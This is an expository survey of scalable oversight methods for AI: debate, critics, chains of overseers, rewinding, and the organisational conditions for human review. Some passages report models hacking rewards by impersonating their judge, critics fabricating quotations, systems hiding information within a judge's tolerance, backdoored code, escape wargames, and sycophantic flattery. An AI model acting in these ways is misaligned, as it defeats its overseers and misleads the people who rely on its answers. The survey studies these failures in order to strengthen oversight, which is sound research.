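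Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and Krueger's team proposed a month later, splits the judging instead of the task. Suppose developers want an AI to write a fantasy novel, but reading every draft would take too long. They first train AI assistants for narrower jobs that people can judge directly, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar and following how the characters develop. A person then uses the assistants' reports to rate whole novels, and the developers use the ratings to train the novel-writing AI. That AI could later help people judge something harder.

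If the person forgets to ask about some aspect of the novel, training may push that aspect in any direction. For example, the AI writing it might learn to copy passages from other books if no assistant checks for that. Small errors might also accumulate from one level to the next. Suppose each answer depends on two answers from the level below, so that an answer six levels up depends on 64 at the bottom. If each of the 64 is independently right 99% of the time, and any error spoils the result, the final answer is right about 53% of the time. Leike and Krueger's team leave open whether errors would accumulate like this, and suggest training some agents to find and correct them.

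### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether human judges who each assess one step of an argument can together reach a sound verdict on the whole. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported it with smaller claims, each backed by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against the smaller claims. Each judge saw a single step, such as one small claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The researchers accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

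They collected at least four judgements on each step of 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The results depended heavily on how they combined these judgements.

| Rule for passing a step | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly the lowest estimate is above 23% | 42% | 91% | 69% |
| The 25th percentile of estimates is above 50% | 50% | 60% | 59% |
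| The median estimate is above 75% | 25% | 60% | 55% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The researchers chose the best rule after seeing the results, so 69% probably overstates how well the rule would do on new arguments. The same kind of tuning raised accuracy to 55% even for judges who had seen no evidence.

The instability arose partly because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Requiring every step to pass also makes it easy to reject true claims. If judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps, an argument with 5 sound steps passes 59% of the time and one with 20 passes 12% of the time. Longer arguments with simpler steps, which Ought hoped would work better, would do so only if judges made far fewer mistakes on each step.

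Other faults lay outside the step a judge could see. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was so scattered that no short quotation could show this. Most of the false claims that judges accepted involved missing evidence they had overlooked. Ought suggested, but did not test, letting the second expert explain an objection in words, which might have helped here.

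Splitting the work does not necessarily help AI judges much either. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines judges that pick a side when the evidence for a claim conflicts, even though they are allowed to report the conflict. When four models broke down the evidence before giving a verdict, they corrected between 42% and 55% of these mistakes. But in one comparison, this removed 17 cases of wrongly picking a side and added 11 of wrongly reporting a conflict. The model had mostly become more likely to report a conflict, not much better at recognising one.

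### Chains of overseers

Even with help, a person may be too far behind the strongest system to judge it. In a chain of overseers, people first establish that a fairly weak model is trustworthy. That model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, until the chain reaches the system people want to control. Leike notes that it is hard to know when an assistant deserves this trust, because its work soon goes beyond what people can evaluate. A capable model might also recognise which tasks its overseers can check and behave well only on those.

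Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often a chain would hold. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it, and they rate both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the overseer's score and E_H the opponent's. A player who is 400 points behind therefore wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

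Each model also has a general score, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. If two models are 400 points apart, people would prefer the stronger one's answer about ten times out of 11. The odds in an oversight game may be different, because general ability may help one side more than the other. Engels and colleagues had many pairs of models play four games, then fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with the general score. From these lines they calculated how often a chain with the best number of links would succeed across a 400-point gap in general score.

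| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two opposing debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, identify the one player who is secretly killing the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping, while another model narrates the events | 9.4% |

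The success rate for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. In all four games, success generally falls further as the gap widens.

In debate and wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents gained little. In backdoor code, general ability helped the opponent more because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. They were no better at hiding a working backdoor from the overseer.

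Whether more links help depends on which side has the easier job. Every link has to hold, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. The table applies the formula to a gap of 400 points, assuming that general ability helps both sides equally. In the middle column, an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched. In the last column, the overseer gets an extra 400 points because its job is easier.

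| Links in the chain | Evenly matched game | Game that favours the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Each extra link in a chain of overseers makes the steps smaller but adds another chance to fail. Extra links are worth having only if overseeing is easier than escaping oversight, which is a version of the assumption that judging is easier than producing. Even then the gain is modest, because a ten-link chain that must hold 99% of the time needs each link to hold 99.9% of the time.

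These estimates are too rough to predict how often real oversight would fail. Engels and colleagues ran only single games and calculated the results for chains by assuming that one link's success does not affect the next. They also told models to act as opponents instead of training them to be deceptive, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. Their method is more useful than the estimates because it could show whether a proposed form of oversight improves or worsens as both sides become more capable.

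### When reviewers share blind spots

Critics, subtasks and chains all use several AI systems, and a company may hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a fault 4% of the time. If they always miss the same faults, the figure is 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, when each misses a share m, they jointly miss

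m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers who each miss 20% jointly miss 12%, three times as much as independent ones.

Adding more reviewers may not help much. Ten independent reviewers that each miss 20% of faults would together miss only about one fault in ten million. But if every model of a certain type misses the same 10% of faults, adding more reviewers of that type can't bring the miss rate below 10%.

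In the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the model that critiqued the summaries had also written some of them, so it probably had the same gaps in knowledge in both roles. OpenAI also uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Developers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by the model, and on 53% of its comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar, and the gap may only reflect developers treating the two kinds of code differently. But in their test on known faults, the reviewer's catch rate fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code when they gave it less time to think. Trębacz warns that such a model might come to write code with problems that its own reviewer fails to flag.

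Splitting a task does not remove the problem if copies of one model answer all the subquestions. The copies may all make the same error about construction costs, for instance, and a person who sees them agree will be wrongly reassured.

Correlated failures affect chains differently, making it more likely that every link holds. If each of two links holds 80% of the time, both hold 64% of the time when failures are independent and 80% when they always fail together. But if an overseer misses a fault in the next model, that model may miss the same fault in its successor, in which case the later links give people no second chance to discover it.

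There is some evidence that a second model can detect a model's errors better than the model's own uncertainty can. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and measured the probability a second model assigned to the words of the answer. In one example, the first model confidently but wrongly gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the second assigned that date a low probability. On MMLU, a knowledge test, the second model rated a wrong answer as less probable than a right one 73% of the time, on average. The first model's own uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones only 59% of the time, where 50% is chance.

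The second model did not have to be much stronger than the first. Across the pairs tested on MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found no significant link between the gap in accuracy and how well the method worked, and some models of similar size from different developers checked each other well. On questions about general facts, a stronger checker helped, and for some pairs the first model's own uncertainty was a better indicator of errors. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The method cannot flag an error that both models rate as plausible, and leading models may share more such errors if they are trained on similar data.

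Models may also share a bias toward their own kind of work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a report that tested six recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks drawn from the group's own work. It found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A reviewer with this bias could reject a sound human correction and keep the model's original mistake.

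A company can measure how much a second reviewer adds by running both on outputs with known faults and counting how many of the first reviewer's misses the second one catches. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20% of faults. A second reviewer that also catches 80%, but has nearly the same blind spots, might catch a tenth of those misses, leaving 18% of faults undetected. A weaker reviewer that catches only 60%, but has different blind spots, might catch half of them, leaving 10% undetected.

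## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

A second AI system is more useful as a reviewer if it is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) therefore proposes making two systems compete. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements that attack the weakest point in the other's case. A person decides which system said the most useful true things. Developers train both on these verdicts, so each learns to avoid claims its opponent can refute. Users of the finished system get its answer without a debate.

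The proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. In that case, both systems do best by telling the truth. The rules allow them to give the same answer, but most experiments assign the two sides opposite answers, so one of them always argues for something false.

### Narrowing a disagreement to one small question

A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. Suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many primes there are up to 100. Alice says 26, but the true number is 25. The judge can test whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to test a hundred. Alice has to split the range in two and give a count for each half, and the judge checks that the counts add up to 26. If they do, at least one of the counts must be false. Bob names a half with a false count, and Alice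 has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Part that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 up to 50, 11 above | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 up to 75, 5 above | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 up to 88, 3 above | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 1 up to 94, 2 above | 95–100 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 up to 97, 1 above | 98–100 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 1 up to 99, 0 above | 98–99 |
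| 98–99 | 1 | 0 for 98, 1 for 99 | 99 |

The judge now only has to decide whether 99 is prime. It is 9 × 11, so Alice loses. The judge has checked seven additions and one number. Settling a dispute over the primes up to a trillion would take about 40 splits.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) applies debate to code review. One system writes a long code change, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. They trace the function step by step until they disagree only about how one library behaves in the version the company runs. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

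For debate to work, refuting one of an opponent's points has to be enough to win, even if the opponent made several others. People may find that rule unnatural. If one system makes a moving argument and a weak one, and its opponent refutes the weak one, a judge may still side with the moving argument.

### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues used theoretical computer science to estimate how much debate could expand the range of questions a judge can answer. They replaced the human judge with a program that can carry out only quick checks. Alone, the program can answer only questions that have a quick method. If one system gives it an answer with supporting evidence, it can also answer questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. With two opposing systems and enough turns, it can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with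 a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. One example is who wins a game of Go, with perfect play, when the number of moves is limited.

Interactive proofs with a single prover can solve the same class of problems as debate. But *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that these proofs, unlike the result for debate, don't carry over to calculations that consult an outside source, such as human judgement.

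The theorem assumes that both systems play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. To name the false half each time, Bob had to know how many primes it contained. The theorem also assumes that the judge gets every small question right. Suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime, an easy mistake because its factors are 7 and 13. Alice can then claim 91 as the extra prime, and Bob will trace the false count to that number and lose. A dishonest debater can steer the dispute to the one number the judge gets wrong, even if the judge is right about the other 99.

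Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether people judge well enough. They worry that people will cling to what they already believe. They suggest remedies including a majority vote of several judges and research into which questions people judge badly.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar argued for different digits, and each revealed three pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar did not have to. A judge should therefore make both sides commit to a definite claim at the start.

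### Early experiments against a lone adviser

Later researchers tested debate in ordinary language and compared it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison and assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. They wanted to imitate the worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model learns to sound truthful without being truthful. The even split also gave judges no reason to favour either answer before the conversation began.

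This choice makes consultancy easy to beat, because a judge who always agrees with the adviser scores only 50%. A win for debate therefore shows that hearing an opponent helps the judge when the adviser is often wrong. It doesn't show that debate works better than trusting a good model.

Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. Of the 19 debaters and judges, 12 were students on New York University's debate team. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used a similar design in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), with GPT-4 Turbo as the debater and adviser.

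| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Much of the difference in the first row comes from how well the human advisers lied. When they argued for the wrong answer, they deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal decisive evidence that an opponent would have quoted. GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, so an opponent could add little.

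Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the correct answer than for the wrong one, which was the hope behind the original proposal. The quotations may have been essential, though. Khan and colleagues note that without them a debater could invent another version of the story, and the judge could not tell.

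In these experiments, the debaters were stronger only because they had read something the judge had not. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested other kinds of capability gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used AI models as judges and 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Judges did clearly better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judges could not see. On the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none.

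Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges then found the adviser equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. When an opponent argued against the adviser's answer, judges accepted correct answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

### Judges with wrong beliefs, and a stronger comparison

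Reviewers often begin with an opinion about the claim they are judging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with differing beliefs about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims by 6.9 percentage points overall, while consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge, lowered it by 1.3 points.

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a larger set of experiments, with 507 human judgements, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, and recruited judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. The judges picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single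 adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain is less impressive than it looks, because a group that starts at 41.3% would move towards 50% if the debate merely led people to guess again, and the consultancy group happened to start ten points higher. The final score of 57.6% matters more, and it is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some judges answered a question on a related point after the debate and scored 58.4%, with a margin of error that included 50%. Combining several judges' votes worked better. Majority votes rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate produced no measurable improvement.

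AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but cut that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In three-member panels made up of copies of one model, a lone judge with the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the lone correct judge gave up its answer 18.7% of the time, and the lone wrong judge switched to the correct one 25.8% of the time. A company that uses AI judges has reason to mix models and to count their votes before they confer.

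None of these 2025 and 2026 comparisons used open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses its own answer. Recchia and colleagues prefer it as the fairer test. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used it in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, with AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree, and the judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

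Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model. In those three, the judge's catch rate rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its false alarm rate stayed about the same. Debate had no effect in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a company could test whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and whether the judge checks the critic's objections.

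A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This suggests that a company reviewing finished work could save the cost of a full debate. The original proposal, however, was to use debate in training, where an opponent can change what the first system learns to output.

### Training models to debate

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a direct test of this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. One version received a reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. The other also faced a critic, played by the same model, that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only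 to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting text that impersonated it, and almost all its solutions did this well before the end of training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. With a critic it was 74.7%, so debate closed 45% of that gap. More importantly, accuracy with a critic then stayed near its peak, so a company that could not measure accuracy would lose less of it by training for too long.

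The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic often fabricated quotations. Letting the first system reply offset much of the damage. Kenton and colleagues think models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. Their results are encouraging for mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but do not show that debate would work on tasks without clear right answers.

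This was a research run, and none of these studies reports a laboratory using debate to train or oversee a model in production. The AI code reviewer that OpenAI uses daily comes closest, since it resembles a debate with one critique and no formal reply.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The main theoretical objection to debate is that, when the systems have limited computing power, a dishonest one can build a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

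In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Bob learns from a fast test that the claim is false, but the test does not find the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but neither Alice nor Bob knows which.

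Bob has to guess which range to dispute. If Alice keeps dividing the chosen range into ten, there is one chance in a million that Bob's range still contains a factor after six rounds. The debate will almost certainly end with a candidate that is not a factor, and the judge will rule for Alice. The judge cannot simply accept Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because Bob could make the same objection to a sound argument.

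According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose without prompting in experiments that Barnes described in 2020. An earlier protocol, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), avoids the problem by making the systems write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. An honest system can then win without much more computing power than the argument requires. For a code change, however, the systems would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, so the debate would save much less effort.

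### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer protocol, prover–estimator debate, changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and bets that it is too high or too low. They examine that smaller claim in the same way in later rounds, until a person judges the last one.

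In the example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range has a 90% chance of containing none. Suppose Alice bets that 90% is too low for some range. The bet gains 0.1 points if Alice picks one of the nine ranges without a factor and loses 0.9 if Alice picks the one that contains it. Since Alice doesn't know which range that is, the average gain is zero, and Bob's verdict that the number is not prime stands. If Alice's original claim were true and Alice could support each part of it, Bob's doubts would be mistaken and Alice could gain points by betting against them.

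Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can counter a dishonest prover with limited extra computing, even when the argument is obfuscated. An honest prover needs more favourable conditions. It must be able to answer every smaller claim in its argument, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε, where a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

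For example, suppose the claim is that a majority of studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps, all of which must hold, ρ can be as high as 100. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it. Rejecting such claims is a safe way to fail, but it may exclude much of mathematics and software, where a single wrong step can overturn the result.

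The guarantee is also weak for deep arguments. An honest prover can count on an average payoff of only

1/ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of levels into which the argument divides. With ρ at 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096 on a scale from −1 to 1, and with ρ at 10 it is one in a million. Actual payoffs may be larger, but a reward as small as the guaranteed one would be hard to detect during training. Bob's estimates would have to be correspondingly precise, and the proven limit on the computing this requires grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims at each level.

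The protocol also needs reliable human judgement in the last round and training that finds the best strategies. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects with a new definition of stability. No experiment has yet shown how often arguments about real work are stable enough.

### Correct verdicts that still mislead

Debate may leave a judge with a false impression even if it always produces the right verdict. A system can usually win with many different sets of true statements, and it can choose which to present, in what order and with what emphasis. For instance, two systems might correctly settle whether a bridge design is safe while one of them selects accurate details that make a reliable supplier look unreliable.

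In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) mathematically analyse a debate protocol in which a system reports a long series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. The system can shift its reports slightly within that tolerance to convey information unrelated to the question. Each shift conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the system still wins the debate. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work.

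Their model measures how much hidden information a debate contains, not whether people notice it or come to believe something false. But it shows that the usual measure of success, the share of correct verdicts, would not detect the problem.

### Learning from the judge's verdicts

Training may not find a winning honest strategy even when one exists. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) assume that the systems must learn the judge's standards from the verdicts alone. They construct cases in which opposing systems never learn the correct answers, but two cooperating systems learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating systems can choose statements whose verdicts reveal the judge's standards, instead of choosing statements to win as opponents do.

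Judging errors can also do more harm in debate than errors in ordinary training labels. When a system learns from labels in a comparable setting, its error rate can approach the share of labels that are wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some debates every learner makes many times more mistakes than the judge, with no upper limit on the multiple. With a multiple of 20, a judge who is wrong about 1% of debates could leave the system wrong about 20% of questions. These are worst cases, and the paper does not estimate how common they are, but they suggest that a few random errors by the judge may not always average out.

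### Rewinding one system instead of using two

Debate assumes that at least one side will argue for the truth. Guan and colleagues propose a method that needs only one system, which may be dishonest. The method relies on a company being able to save the exact state of an AI model and restore it later, as a player does with a video game.

Suppose an AI system examines a company's records and concludes that the company broke no law. The conclusion rests on 100,000 small judgements, such as whether a particular payment looks improper, which is too many for people to repeat. But suppose the conclusion would stay the same even if any 5% of these judgements changed. Then if the conclusion is false, more than 5% of the judgements must be wrong, and a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong judgement. The protocol uses separate mathematical checks to confirm that the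 conclusion follows from the judgements.

If the checker asked for 59 judgements one after another, a dishonest system could adapt each answer to the earlier questions. The checker therefore saves the system's state once the system has fixed its full list, and restores that state before asking for each entry. The system cannot adapt to the other questions because it has no memory of them.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on calculations that consult a digit-recognition program up to 67 million times. The checker typically consulted the program about 76 times and had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. By the usual sampling formula, 76 checks can give that much certainty only if a false result requires nearly a third of the answers to be wrong. The method would therefore not help with a conclusion that depends on a handful of judgements, such as whether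 one line of code opens a security hole. The guarantee also fails if the system can keep notes anywhere the checker does not restore, so an agent with access to the internet or a shared folder would first have to lose that access.

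## What human overseers need from their organisation

Every method of oversight described so far relies on a person to make some judgements and act on them. That person may be able to recognise a fault and still not prevent it, because they are tired, out of practice, badly rewarded or unable to stop a release. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 is a well-documented example.

### The GPT-4o update

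OpenAI had revised GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing such updates. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests looked for serious harms. A small number of users tried the new version in A/B tests, which compare ratings and usage across versions. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a kind of spot check the company calls a "vibe check".

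The automated tests and A/B tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

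Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), cites three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about the new version's sycophancy. Four employees said that users preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily, which had become an important measure for the company. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than the testers' concern.

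Several things had gone wrong, and each needed a different remedy. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The A/B tests could not fill this gap, because they measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether users liked the answers. Finally, the people who sensed a problem could not block the release, and they had only a vague concern to set against numerical evidence.

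OpenAI promised to treat faults of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- give spot checks more weight in the final decision;
- let volunteers try some versions early;
- improve its automated tests and A/B tests;
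- publish the known limitations of each update.

The promise to block releases on qualitative evidence matters most here, because a new sycophancy test will not catch the next fault that nobody has thought to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored after withdrawing the update was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI did not return to an even earlier version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

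### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that help to tell such failures apart. An overseer needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. They also need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to see a risk and know how to reduce it. The third condition is self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive and carry out a decision. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. The ChatGPT testers apparently had fitting intentions and at least some of the knowledge, but very little causal power.

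### Staying attentive

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. The many requests led to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone does not show that users were careless.

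Better evidence comes from a study of 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Tiredness may not explain the whole decline, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

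In Anthropic's auto mode, now the default for most plans, a classifier reviews each command in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People stopped only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so adding human review would have raised the catch rate by about 0.6 percentage points.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects, and the announcement gives no false alarm rate for the people or the classifier. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% for obvious dangers is very low, and a large capability gap cannot explain it. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

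Rare faults are hard to watch for even without a stream of requests. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about operators of automated industrial plants, cites research showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for unlikely faults, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. The same question applies to Anthropic's classifier, which is an alarm of this kind.

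People also learn to pay less attention during long periods without trouble. If a developer sees 100 requests a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one will appear about once every 100 working days. On all the other days, approving everything unread has no bad consequences. Sterz and colleagues cite earlier research that calls the result "learned carelessness". They note that turning to other tasks can be rational when a system nearly always works, which is one source of automation bias.

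### Why more reliable AI makes attention expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have turned this observation into an economic model, which Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises. In their model, it costs more to keep people checking an AI system as the system becomes more reliable, a result they call the human–AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a company cannot see how carefully a reviewer works, so it pays a bonus R for every output that turns out to be correct. A careful check costs the reviewer k in time and effort. If the AI's output was already correct, the reviewer gets the bonus with or without checking. Checking earns extra money only if the output is faulty, which has probability p, and the reviewer then catches and corrects the fault, which has probability c. A careful check is therefore worth the reviewer's while only if

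R > k/(pc)

If a check costs the reviewer $1 of effort and catches 80% of faults, the bonus must exceed $12.50 when the AI's error rate is 10%, $125 when it is 1%, and $1,250 when it is 0.1%. The company would pay nearly all of this money for outputs that were correct before review.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the minimum needed to keep reviewers careful rises as the AI's error rate falls, even under schemes more elaborate than a simple bonus. These include paying for a random sample of checked outputs, for overall accuracy or for agreement with other reviewers. However, the proven minimum for these schemes rises much more slowly than the simple bonus. For a reviewer who values every extra dollar equally, it doubles when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, while the simple bonus has to rise a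 hundredfold. The model also assumes that the company cannot fine reviewers. Large fines for missed faults could keep them careful without such high average pay, but few people would accept a job on those terms.

According to Wharton, a company might rationally limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. A better option, where it exists, is an AI whose strengths and weaknesses are predictable, because reviewers can then concentrate on the tasks it does poorly.

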